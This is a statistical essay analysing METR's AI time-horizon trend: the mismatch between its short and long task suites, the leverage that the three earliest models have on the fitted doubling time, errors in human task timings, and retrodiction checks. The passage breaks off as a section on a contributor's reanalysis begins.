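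### The gap and the jump

Few tasks in METR's suites take between 15 seconds and four minutes. This gap spans four doublings, a third of the doublings between the time horizons of GPT-2 and o3. Within the gap, the logistic curve mostly connects results from one kind of task with results from another.

Kwa and colleagues also report a sudden drop in success rates between SWAA tasks under one minute and HCAST tasks over one minute. Some decline is normal because longer tasks should be harder. For GPT-4, with a horizon of 5.4 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the formula predicts 89% success at 30 seconds and 81% at one minute. A much sharper drop at that point suggests that something besides length makes the HCAST tasks harder.

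The most likely cause is that HCAST requires a model to work as an agent, which includes recovering when a command fails. Kwa and colleagues found that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of the 31 failed runs they examined, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. That version of GPT-4 scored 97% on SWAA, where this weakness could not affect the result.

METR cannot easily measure the size of the jump. Examiners often put two exams on one scale by having some candidates sit both, but this works only if those candidates get a fair number of questions right and a fair number wrong on each. No model does that here, because the three early models fail nearly all the longer tasks and the later ones get nearly all of SWAA right. The connection between the suites therefore depends almost entirely on how long the tasks take humans.

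The models' own scores can add little, as GPT-4's results show. At a slope of 0.6, its score of 98% is consistent with questions that take 3.6 seconds, but at that score it failed only one or two questions. If one of those is faulty and GPT-4's true success rate is 99.5%, the same calculation gives 0.7 seconds, so a single bad question can change the suite's apparent difficulty by a factor of five. Testing more models would not help if they all failed the same question.

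### Does the straight line hold only for the short tasks?

Before fitting any horizons, Kwa and colleagues checked that the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for models. They plotted each task's average success rate across all models against the logarithm of its human time. A straight line fitted to the data falls by about seven percentage points per doubling of human time and accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates between tasks (R² ≈ 0.8).

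*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) objects that this line seems to fit well only for SWAA. Among tasks longer than a minute, shash42 saw an almost vertical cloud of points and expected a separate line through them to have a very low R². The post mainly criticizes the small number of tasks between one and four hours, but this objection concerns the whole scale, because METR would have no basis for extending it to HCAST if human time predicted difficulty only within SWAA.

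A reader of the post tested this by refitting the line without SWAA. The slope hardly changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling, but R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The reader also found that Spearman's correlation, which measures whether longer tasks tend to be harder without assuming a straight line, weakened from −0.90 to −0.71. Human time therefore still predicts difficulty among the longer tasks, but much less well than the results for all tasks together suggest. The cloud looked vertical partly because many points overlap at the bottom right of the plot, where tasks are long and success is rare.

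A METR researcher replied that R² falls when the range of task lengths is narrower. If every task took 47 minutes, length could not explain any of the differences in success, and R² would be zero. The researcher added that METR built SWAA partly to widen the range, because this should raise R² only if the relationship is real.

The narrower spread of task lengths is a good explanation for the fall in R². If the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, R² falls from 0.83 to 0.51 when the spread of log lengths shrinks by a factor of about 2.2. Leaving out the 66 short tasks, which are hundreds of times shorter than a typical HCAST task, accounts for most of that reduction in spread.

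But it also means that the high R² is weak evidence that the two suites share a scale. Most of it comes from the contrast between tasks of a few seconds, which models usually complete, and tasks of an hour or more, which they often fail. That contrast would be just as strong if every SWAA time were three times too short. The similar slopes don't establish a shared scale either, because most models already score between 97% and 100% on SWAA, so even much easier questions would barely raise the average or change the line.

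The same reader also fitted an S-shaped curve that did not have to reach 100% for very short tasks. The curve levelled off at 70% without SWAA and slightly above 100% with it. Much of this gap may be explained by GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are included in the averages and fail nearly all the longer tasks. If these are three of about 15 models, the average on HCAST could not exceed 80% even if all the others were perfect. The remaining shortfall of about ten percentage points could come from the demands of agent work or from having so few HCAST tasks near one minute.

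### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

A line fitted to the full range can hide a stretch where human time tells us little about difficulty. One example is the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found in October 2026. They started from a version of METR's formula in which all models have the same slope:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

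Here p is the probability of success, t is human time, α is the model's ability and β is the shared slope. They then replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

The curve f, which is the same for all models, converts human time into difficulty for AI. It may bend but never falls, so a longer task can never count as easier on average. If METR's assumption were correct, f would be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian fixed its value at the shortest and longest tasks, so a curve that is flatter than a straight line in one place must be steeper in another.

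They also fitted a more detailed version that lets each task's difficulty vary around the curve. It accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family, and for the fact that repeated runs tend to give the same result. If runs were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but in METR's data this happens in 83%. Treating these runs as independent would give them too much weight, because they mostly repeat the same information.

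In the flat stretch of the fitted curve, a typical 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI than a typical two-minute task, although it took people 15 times as long. The rest of the curve was close to a straight line.

To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted their formulas to four groups, predicted the results for the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Both new versions predicted better than the straight-line formula on all 12 measures, which combined four ways of scoring a prediction with three ways of weighting the tasks. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their corrected horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most single models the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling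 all 26 models.

METR (2026) had tried flexible curves earlier in the year, including monotone ones, fitting a separate curve for each model. These did not predict held-out results better than the best straight-line version. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate fits are probably the reason, since a shared curve can draw on all the models' results at once.

They do not identify a cause for the flat stretch, but at least two are plausible. One is that the time people spend on these tasks may include a lot of work that is easy for models. Kwa and colleagues describe an HCAST task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents. When METR gave the files meaningless names and no longer told people which report to look in, the human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report under a slightly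 wrong name and then guessed. In the altered version, it searched more broadly.

Short agent tasks may also share a minimum difficulty, whatever their length. To complete even a two-minute HCAST task, a model has to understand the instructions, issue valid commands and submit a result. A model that cannot do this will fail 2-minute and 30-minute tasks alike, and one that can will complete many of both. Length would matter only when the task itself was harder than these steps. This would explain why success drops sharply at the start of HCAST and then changes little with length.

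### What the curve shows about tasks under a minute

Nguyen and Fithian write little about tasks under one minute. Their plots of success over time start with 15-second tasks, near the upper end of SWAA. They name no model older than GPT-4, and their data come from TH1.1, for which METR did not remeasure the three early models. Below one minute, the shape of the curve therefore depends on models that get nearly every SWAA question right. A single faulty question can then make a large difference, as happened with GPT-4's score. The evidence that the curve is close to straight is much stronger above 30 minutes than below one minute.

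Two other analyses estimated task difficulty from the models' results, and neither reports a flat stretch. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, without using human time. A single straight line relating these difficulties to METR's human times across SWAA, HCAST and RE-Bench had an R² of 0.81. Each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time.

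This supports the idea of a common scale, but the R² again covers the whole range and is high largely because the suites are far apart. It could be just as high if the relation were flat for four of the roughly 16 doublings. Liu and colleagues also excluded tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, that no model had solved, because the results do not show how far beyond the models' abilities those tasks are. Similarly, when every model answers a SWAA question correctly, the results do not show how easy it is.

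Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, likewise found little curvature, but noticed a cluster of very short tasks that were easier for models than their length implied. Moss suggests that human time carries almost no information about the difficulty of such tasks. This is plausible for questions that take a few seconds, because much of that time is spent reading. Longer file names could turn a two-second question into a four-second one without making it harder.

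### The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds is below the flat stretch, and GPT-4's is inside it, at 5.4 minutes on TH1 or 3.5 minutes on TH1.1. Several later models are also inside it on TH1, with Claude 3 Opus at 6 minutes, GPT-4o at 9 minutes, and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 18 and 29 minutes. OpenAI's o1, at 39 minutes, is just above it.

If the curve is flat, a small improvement in ability can lengthen a model's horizon a lot. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings. Suppose difficulty rises only as much over this range as it does over one ordinary doubling elsewhere. Then an improvement large enough to raise a model's horizon from one hour to two would also be enough to raise it from 2 minutes to 30. Small errors in measuring ability would have equally large effects on the horizon.

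On METR's original figures, GPT-4's time horizon is 3.2 doublings longer than GPT-3.5's. About 1.7 of those doublings lie between 36 seconds and two minutes, below the flat stretch, and the other 1.4 lie within it. If 5.4 minutes were literally the task length at which GPT-4 succeeds half the time, the 3.2 doublings would therefore overstate how much more capable it is than GPT-3.5.

However, METR's straight-line fit uses a model's results at all lengths, not only those near its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, METR's horizons matched their estimates of ability almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than they matched the corrected horizons. METR's figures between 2 and 30 minutes are therefore better understood as ratings of ability than as literal task lengths. On this reading, each doubling on METR's chart represents a similar gain in ability, so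 the growth from GPT-4 to o1 is not merely a product of the flat stretch.

The match covers only the models in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, so it is not evidence that the ratings of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 belong on the same scale. Those ratings depend on whether the SWAA tasks are placed correctly relative to the longer ones, and the later models' results provide the least evidence about that part of the scale.

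### How large the mismatch could be

The difference in format probably makes the early models look too capable. They answered questions without having to use tools, and could guess on many of them. On agent tasks of the same length, GPT-3.5 would presumably do worse, and its horizon would be shorter than 36 seconds, but no available result shows how much shorter. GPT-2's two-second horizon can hardly be compared with horizons on agent tasks, because nobody could read instructions, run a command and submit an answer in that time.

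The difference in timing methods has the opposite effect, making early models' horizons too short relative to those of later models. HCAST times include the time spent on instructions and submission, so the same work counts as longer on HCAST than on SWAA. METR's employees were probably also quicker than contractors would have been, which would add to the difference.

The recordings give a rough idea of the overhead from reading and submission. If these take 25 to 75% of a ten-minute task, they take 2.5 to 7.5 minutes. Kwa and colleagues note that some of this overhead doesn't depend on the task's difficulty. If all of it were the same for longer tasks, removing it would have the following effect.

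| Human time on HCAST | Time without the overhead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.5 to 7.5 minutes | 1.3 to 4 times |
| 1 hour | 52.5 to 57.5 minutes | 1.04 to 1.14 times |
| 4 hours | 232.5 to 237.5 minutes | 1.01 to 1.03 times |

A factor of four is close to an upper limit for this source of error, because SWAA times also include reading the question. An overhead of 50%, the midpoint of the range, gives a factor of two, which is a reasonable estimate for tasks of about ten minutes. The contractors' unfamiliarity with a project could add to the error, as the SWE-bench repairs suggest. It would probably add much less than the eightfold difference found in those repairs, because METR designed HCAST tasks to need little background.

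If the factor is two, GPT-4's horizon would be about 2.7 minutes when timed as in SWAA, instead of 5.4, and the increase from GPT-3.5 would be about 4.5-fold instead of ninefold. Growth after GPT-4 would then be faster than the chart shows, because overhead makes up a smaller share of the time on longer tasks. At o3's horizon of 110 minutes, removing 2.5 to 7.5 minutes changes the result by only 2 to 7%. The difference in timing could therefore shift about one doubling of growth from before GPT-4 to after it, with almost no change in total growth from GPT-2 to o3.

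## How much of the fitted doubling time rests on the three earliest models?

When METR fits a straight line to the chart, a model released far from the average date affects the slope much more than one released close to it. Nine of the 12 leading models on the 2025 chart came out in the 25 months from March 2023 to April 2025. The other three, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, came out over the four years before that. They account for 72% of the weight in the slope, so an error in their horizons changes it far more than the same error in GPT-4's.

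### How the line weights each model

METR uses ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If y is the base-2 logarithm of a model's horizon and d its release date, the slope of that line is:

b = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²

The sums run over all models, and d̄ and ȳ are the average date and the average logarithm. The slope b is in doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days.

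The same formula can be written as a weighted average:

b = Σ wᵢ · (yᵢ − ȳ)/(dᵢ − d̄), where wᵢ = (dᵢ − d̄)² / Σ(dⱼ − d̄)²

Each fraction is the slope of a line from the centre of the data to one model's point. GPT-2 came out 1,614 days before the average date, and its horizon is 7.3 doublings below the average, which gives 221 days per doubling. The figures for o3 are 639 days and 3.9 doublings, or 163 days per doubling. The weight w is the model's squared distance from the average date, divided by the sum of the squared distances for all models. GPT-2 is about two and a half times as far from the average date as o3, so it has over six times the weight.

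The table uses the dates and horizons that *AI Doubling Rate* copies from METR. It includes the 12 models up to o3 that had a longer horizon than every earlier model. Kwa and colleagues also count 12 frontier models.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon | Days from average date | Weight in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2.4 sec | −1,614 | 45.0% |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 sec | −1,145 | 22.6% |
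| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36.3 sec | −489 | 4.1% |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | −125 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | +112 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | +301 | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 18.7 min | +339 | 2.0% |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 22.0 min | +423 | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 29.6 min | +463 | 3.7% |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 41.1 min | +507 | 4.4% |
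| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56.1 min | +588 | 6.0% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 96 min | +639 | 7.1% |

The average date is 17 July 2023. The squared distances of the three early models are 2.60, 1.31 and 0.24 million, a total of 4.15 million. For all 12 models the total is 5.79 million, so the early models' share is 72%. The top of the slope formula comes to 27,934, and dividing by 5.79 million gives 0.00482 doublings per day, or one doubling every 207 days. This matches METR's published figure. (Kwa and colleagues give o3 a horizon of 110 minutes rather than 96, but this changes the doubling time by less than a day.)

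A point's leverage is its weight plus 1/n, where n is the number of points. GPT-2's leverage is 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.53. If GPT-2's horizon doubled, the line at its release date would rise by 0.53 doublings, just over half as much as the point itself. The leverage of o3 is 0.15.

A point with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, so it will usually lie close to the line even if its value is wrong. GPT-2 is about half a doubling above METR's line, which passes through 1.7 seconds at GPT-2's release date. A line fitted to the other 11 models would pass through 1.2 seconds at that date, a full doubling below GPT-2's measured horizon. That is fairly close for an extrapolation to 15 months before the earliest of those models, but two of the 11 are GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose horizons depend on the same short tasks.

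Leverage also makes some known problems less important. Six of the 12 models have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time humans take on a task is a weak guide to its difficulty. These six models together have only 11% of the weight. Halving all six horizons would lengthen the doubling time from 207 to 219 days.

### Moving the points

If a model's horizon changes by δ doublings, the slope changes by:

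Δb = (dᵢ − d̄) · δ / Σ(dⱼ − d̄)²

A single doubling changes the slope by 5.8% for GPT-2, 2.3% for o3, and less than half a percent for GPT-4. The next table applies this formula to larger errors and to the corrections suggested in the earlier sections.

| Change to the horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 207 days |
| GPT-4 ten times longer | 211 days |
| GPT-2 ten times longer (24 seconds) | 257 days |
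| GPT-2 ten times shorter (0.24 seconds) | 174 days |
| GPT-2 at 3 seconds | 211 days |
| GPT-2 at 0.5 seconds | 183 days |
| Correction for guessing (GPT-2 at 1.1 seconds, GPT-3 at 6) | 191 days |
| All three early models two times longer | 235 days |
| All three early models three times longer | 254 days |
| All three early models three times shorter | 175 days |

A tenfold error in GPT-2's horizon would seriously distort the fitted doubling time, but GPT-2's test results make an error that large unlikely. For the doubling time to reach 240 days, the upper end of METR's 95% interval, GPT-2's horizon would have to be 12 seconds. That is longer than GPT-3's horizon, even though GPT-3 did clearly better on the same questions.

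An error that affects all three early models in the same way is harder to rule out, because it leaves their order intact. A much smaller error of this kind is also enough to change the result. If all three horizons are too short by a factor of 2.25, correcting them raises the doubling time to 240 days.

In its January 2026 note, METR accepted a time horizon for GPT-2 of anywhere from half a second to three seconds, which corresponds to doubling times of 183 to 211 days. Both doubling times are within METR's interval and would support the claim of a doubling every six or seven months. But they differ by about 15%, which is more than several of the effects that critics of the trend have argued over.

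Correcting for guessing shortens the doubling time by 16 days, to 191 days. The correction lowers the early models' estimated time horizons, which increases the estimated growth from them to o3. The corrected doubling time is still well inside METR's interval, so Kwa and colleagues were right to treat guessing as a minor problem.

Tripling the horizons represents the case where every HCAST time is three times too long relative to the SWAA times, whether the task takes five minutes or two hours. This could be the case if contractors worked at a third of the speed of METR's own staff. A fixed overhead for reading instructions and submitting answers has a much smaller effect. If the overhead were 2.7 minutes per task, half of GPT-4's horizon, subtracting it from the horizons of the nine later models would give a doubling time of 211 days. The overhead matters most for the two versions of GPT-4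 and for GPT-4o, which together have about 2% of the weight.

The likely corrections also partly cancel. If HCAST times are twice what SWAA's timing method would give for tasks of every length, the doubling time is 235 days. Also correcting for guessing brings it back down to 213 days.

### Errors that the models share

According to METR's note, any single model's horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more for the strongest models. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the individual horizons because they expect most of the errors to be shared across models. If the errors were independent, the slope would be uncertain too.

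The slope formula shows why this helps. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, every y is too high by the same amount, and so is the average ȳ. The differences yᵢ − ȳ therefore stay the same, and so does b. Even if all 12 horizons were ten times too long, the doubling time would still be 207 days. Correcting them would lower the line by 3.3 doublings, so models would reach any given horizon 1.9 years later.

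There is good evidence that modern models' horizon estimates share errors. Tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in difficulty for models, and models tend to struggle with the same ones. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success on each task differed from what the task's length predicts, and found that these differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models. So if METR happens to choose HCAST tasks that are easy for their length, o1 and o3 will both get horizons that are too long.

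GPT-2 would not benefit from the same easy tasks, because its scores of zero on HCAST would not change. Unusually easy SWAA questions would raise GPT-2's horizon but barely affect o3's, because o3 would get nearly all of them right anyway. Errors in the horizon estimates are therefore shared among the three early models and among the nine later ones, but hardly at all between the two groups.

As a rough calculation, suppose each group has a shared error of up to a factor of two (one doubling) in either direction, and the two errors are independent. They combine to √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 doublings, so the mismatch between the groups could be as large as a factor of about 2.7. The doubling time would then be between 178 and 248 days, a range about as wide as METR's interval of 166 to 240.

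The similar width makes sense because METR's resampling draws whole task families, and each family belongs to only one suite, so a draw can combine easy SWAA tasks with hard HCAST tasks. The published interval therefore already accounts for chance in the choice of short tasks and long tasks separately. But every resample keeps the same human times and test formats. If METR's staff answered SWAA questions faster than contractors would have, that bias is present in all 10,000 resamples, so the interval cannot reflect it.

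METR's original fit penalized steep slopes. METR reports that removing this penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The 207-day estimate predates the correction. Even if the correction cut all nine later horizons by the full 20% and left the early ones unchanged, the doubling time would rise only to 215 days.

### METR's sensitivity analysis

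Kwa and colleagues also extended the trend line to forecast when a leading model would have a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. To test how much different sources of error affect this forecast, they made 10,000 random changes to the data for each source and recorded how far the date moved.

Three of the tests resampled the tasks, the runs and the models. Another varied the analysis by including or omitting the weighting for task families and changing the strength of the penalty on slopes. A further test multiplied each task's human time by a random factor, drawn from the actual spread in baseline times. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

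The forecast date for a one-month horizon depends mostly on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues calculate that, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and doubling every 218 days, models would reach one month 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would take 0.6 years longer, and if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

Resampling the models partly tests the dependence on GPT-2, because drawing 12 models from 12 with replacement leaves out any given model about 35% of the time. The test that randomly varies human times is less informative about the early models, because it changes each task's time independently. Even if each SWAA time had an independent error as large as that of a single baseline on a longer task, most of the errors would cancel across the 66 tasks. GPT-2's horizon would typically be off by about 11%, and the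 doubling time by about two days.

None of these tests shifts all the SWAA times in the same direction while leaving the HCAST times unchanged. A trend fitted to the 12 points in the table above reaches a one-month horizon in July 2029, in line with METR's estimate. Tripling the three early horizons moves that date to August 2030, and dividing them by three moves it to October 2028. A threefold mismatch between the SWAA and HCAST times, in either direction, therefore gives a 22-month range of dates, nearly as wide as METR's 80% interval.

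Kwa and colleagues warned that their analysis left out future changes in the trend, which they considered a larger source of uncertainty than anything they tested. They have proved right, since at METR's current estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would grow from 16 hours to 167 hours in only about a year. The 2029 date is therefore now useful mainly for comparing the sizes of different errors.

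### Uncertainty in the human times

ErnestScribbler tested the human times more thoroughly in a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Carrying the uncertainty in each task's time through to the horizons widened their confidence intervals by 14%.

ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, which changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error leaves the doubling time unchanged only if it applies to all tasks. If the same factor applied only to the SWAA times, the 207-day estimate would become 241 or 182 days.

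The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners. Kwa and colleagues say they tried to match people with suitable tasks, so this is quite possible. A task that would take a typical baseliner eight hours might take a strong engineer four. METR would then underestimate how long the hardest tasks take, and therefore the horizons of the best models. True growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

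METR excludes failed attempts, which has a similar effect on long tasks because the people who succeed are probably faster than the rest. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore be underestimating the pace of progress.

METR's note argues that even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Across the 12 models, horizons grew by a factor of 2,400, or 11.2 doublings, from GPT-2 to o3. Suppose the human times are too short by a factor that grows gradually with task length and reaches three at o3's horizon. The true growth is then 12.8 doublings, and the doubling time falls from 207 to 182 days, which is a noticeable change but a small one for a threefold error.

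The wide range offers less protection over shorter periods. Horizons grew by only 4.2 doublings from GPT-4 to o3, so an error that builds up over that stretch is a larger share of the measured growth. The note credits METR researcher Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The newer suite, TH1.1, still has this problem, as METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

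## What happens to the doubling time when the short tasks are dropped?

The three early models carry 72% of the weight in METR's trend line, and their horizons depend on SWAA. An obvious check is to calculate the doubling time without the short tasks, which can mean removing the SWAA tasks from every model's logistic fit, removing the early models from the trend line, or both.

| What the analyst removes | What is left | Doubling time |
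|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 models, all tasks | 207 days |
| SWAA tasks | 12 models, HCAST and RE-Bench | No result, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 have no horizon |
| Early models | Nine models since 2023, all tasks | 188 days |
| SWAA tasks and early models | Models since 2023, HCAST and RE-Bench | 172 days |

The 172-day figure is from Kwa and colleagues. The 188-day figure comes from refitting the line to the nine later models whose dates and horizons appear in the previous section.

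Removing the SWAA tasks also removes GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the trend, because they score zero on all the other tasks. GPT-3.5 has a few successes on HCAST, so a fit might still produce a horizon for it, but the estimate would mean little. It would depend heavily on the slope of GPT-3.5's success curve, which can't be determined without the SWAA results. If we knew only that GPT-3.5 completes 1% of ten-minute tasks, its horizon would be 42 seconds with a slope of 1.2 per doubling of task length, 3 seconds with a slope of 0.6, and 0.2 seconds with a slope of 0.4.

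### Removing the tasks from later models' fits

METR's March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions found that dropping SWAA changed time horizons by less than 10%. The analysis covered 20 models, from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5.3-Codex. It included none of the three early models, so it cannot show whether the trend since 2019 would hold without SWAA.

The small effect is expected because o1's curve, at a slope of 0.6, already predicts 99.6% success on a four-second question. Its SWAA score is 100%, so removing those results hardly moves the curve.

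Unexpected failures on easy tasks have more influence. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it had measured at the time, as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve could now be much steeper. Other models' horizons did not drop substantially. Since removing SWAA alone changes horizons by less than 10%, the failures that affect Opus 4.6's horizon are probably mostly on HCAST tasks of between one and 15 minutes.

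Changes of under 10% could still affect the doubling time if they went in opposite directions for old and new models. In the worst case, dropping SWAA would lengthen the horizons of the four oldest of the nine later models by 10% and shorten those of the five newest by 10%. The doubling time for these nine would then rise from 188 to 208 days. If the directions were reversed, it would fall to 172 days. Changes in the same direction for every model would not change it.

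Kwa and colleagues' results for models from 2024 allow a more direct comparison. The doubling time was about three months on HCAST and RE-Bench, and 104 days with SWAA included. These figures are close, which suggests that large changes in the trend come from the choice of models rather than from including SWAA when fitting the later models.

### Removing the early models from the line

Leaving out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 has a larger effect. In METR's January 2026 update, which included models up to late 2025, the doubling time on TH1 was 196 days for the whole period and 165 days for models since 2023. On TH1.1, it was 131 days for models since 2023. All of these calculations included SWAA in the task suite.

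| Suite | All models | Models since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| TH1.1 | 196 days, using TH1 values for the early models | 131 days (107 to 161) |

The new suite left the long-run doubling time unchanged but cut the recent one by a fifth. METR attributes this to lower horizons for older models and higher horizons for recent ones. These changes affected the shorter series much more because it depends heavily on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. That model has 51% of the weight in a line fitted to the nine later models up to o3, compared with 0.3% in the line through all 12, because without the early models it is the earliest point and lies far from the others.

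Replacing only the two versions' horizons with their lower TH1.1 values (3.5 and 3.6 minutes) shortens the nine-model line's doubling time from 188 to 151 days. The same replacement changes the 12-model line's doubling time by less than a day.

An analyst who drops the early models because they depend on 66 short questions therefore relies on GPT-4 instead. The evidence for GPT-4 is better in one respect, because GPT-4 worked as an agent on the same tasks as its successors. But its horizon is close to the length of the shortest HCAST tasks, where METR has few tasks, and the revision shows how much the estimate can change when the mix of tasks changes.

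The shorter series also gives a less precise slope. Independent noise in the horizons causes an error in the slope that is inversely proportional to the square root of Σ(dᵢ − d̄)², the sum of squared distances from the average date. That sum is 5.79 million for the 12 models and 0.47 million for the nine, so the same amount of noise causes an error 3.5 times as large in the shorter series.

### The retrodiction test

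METR's first trend included neither the short tasks nor the early models, which were not yet part of the project. Kwa and colleagues had used HCAST and RE-Bench to measure nine models from 2023 and 2024 that were at or just behind the frontier. The models' time horizons doubled about every six months, or about every three months among the 2024 models alone.

Only two of the nine models were from 2023, both versions of GPT-4, and they accounted for much of the difference between a doubling time of three months and one of six. Kwa and colleagues concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust. The three-month figure was nonetheless close to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026. Most of the nine models also had horizons in the range where Fithian found that the time humans take on a task is a poor guide to its difficulty, which is another reason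 not to project the trend from these models onto longer tasks.

After adding SWAA and the early models, METR could check the first trend against data from before 2023. Forecasters use the term retrodiction for testing a trend fitted to recent data against earlier data. Kwa and colleagues compared the doubling times of the two series, but the same check works for individual models. The next table shows the line through the nine later models extended back to the early models' release dates.

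| Model | Horizon from extending the later trend | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57 seconds | 36 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 5.1 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 0.9 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

This is a fairly good result for a line that starts in March 2023 and is extrapolated back another four years. The largest error is a factor of 2.6, for GPT-2. The nine horizons used to fit the line include SWAA results, but the March 2026 analysis found that these have little influence on the horizons of models from that period.

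The comparison could have turned out differently, but only within limits. GPT-2's horizon would have been far above the line if it had answered nearly every SWAA question correctly, and if it had answered almost none, METR could have said only that its horizon was well under a few seconds. METR had concentrated on questions of 2 to 15 seconds to measure these models, so it could hardly have measured a horizon of five minutes or a hundredth of a second for GPT-2.

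### Why 11% became 20%

Kwa and colleagues changed how they described the test's result as they revised the paper. In the first version, the doubling time was 212 days for everything since 2019 and 191 days for models since 2023 without SWAA. They wrote that the two growth rates agreed to within 11% (212/191 ≈ 1.11) and that the recent trend retrodicted the longer one well.

By the third version, the doubling times were 207 and 172 days, and their ratio had grown to 1.20. Kwa and colleagues now wrote that the recent trend might be faster, though still within the margin of error. Horizons grow 4.4-fold a year with a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 3.4-fold at 207 days.

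The main reason for the change is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, after the first version had appeared. The first version's recent trend ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the third version added o3, which lay above both lines. The horizons in the previous section's table reproduce most of the change. Without o3, they give a doubling time of 212 days for the whole series, the same as in the first version. Adding o3 shortens it to 207 days. For the later models alone, adding o3 shortens it from 210 days to 188. This 22-day drop is close to the 19-day difference between METR's own two figures.

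The same strong model shifted the recent trend by a tenth, about four times as far as it moved the long trend, because it has 17% of the weight in the recent trend and only 7% in the long one. So the early models did not become any less consistent with the later ones.

The choice of models for the recent trend matters about as much. The nine later models were all record holders, while METR's set also included models that were only near the frontier. Adding one of these, Claude 3 Opus, shortens the doubling time from 188 to 179 days because its horizon of 6.4 minutes is low for March 2024. The remaining gap to METR's 172 days is too small to attribute to SWAA with any confidence.

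### What "within margin of error" is worth

The difference between doubling times of 172 and 207 days is within the margin of error, but this only weakly supports a constant growth rate. With so few models since 2023, even a large difference could fall within that margin.

The scatter of the points around each line gives an idea of the error in each doubling time. The standard formula for a regression slope, which treats the points' deviations from the line as independent, gives a 95% interval of 187 to 233 days for the 12 models and 142 to 280 days for the nine later ones. With an error that wide, any estimate for the later models between about 152 and 324 days (five to ten and a half months) would have been compatible with a true doubling time of 207 days, and METR would have reported agreement.

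Unlike these intervals, METR's come from resampling tasks and runs while keeping the same models. They account for the chance that an unusual set of tasks distorted the result, but not for the chance that a developer happened to release an unusually good model at the end of the series, which is how the 11% became 20%.

The two doubling times are also not independent, because the later models contribute to both. These models have 28% of the weight in the long trend, so an unusually strong o3 shifts both estimates in the same direction. Comparing the later trend with the early models' own horizons avoids this overlap, but the comparison is imprecise. By the same formula, the later trend is compatible with a GPT-2 horizon anywhere from 0.08 to 10 seconds.

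The retrodiction test is therefore better at ruling out drastic breaks in the trend than at confirming a growth rate. A one-minute horizon for GPT-2 would not have fit the later trend. The measured 2.4 seconds fits both exponential growth since 2019 at roughly the recent rate and growth whose rate changed by a third in 2023.

METR's later data give much less support to the claim, in the third version of the paper, that the two rates are statistically indistinguishable. On TH1.1, the interval for models since 2023 ends at 161 days, while the interval for the whole series on TH1 begins at 162. These intervals still do not account for the choice of models, and the early models' values come from the older suite.

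### A contributor's reanalysis

In May 2025, abstractapplic, who had written one of the HCAST tasks, reproduced METR's main result and then repeated the analysis on tasks that seemed more trustworthy. This became the best-known attempt to exclude the short tasks, although that was not its original purpose.

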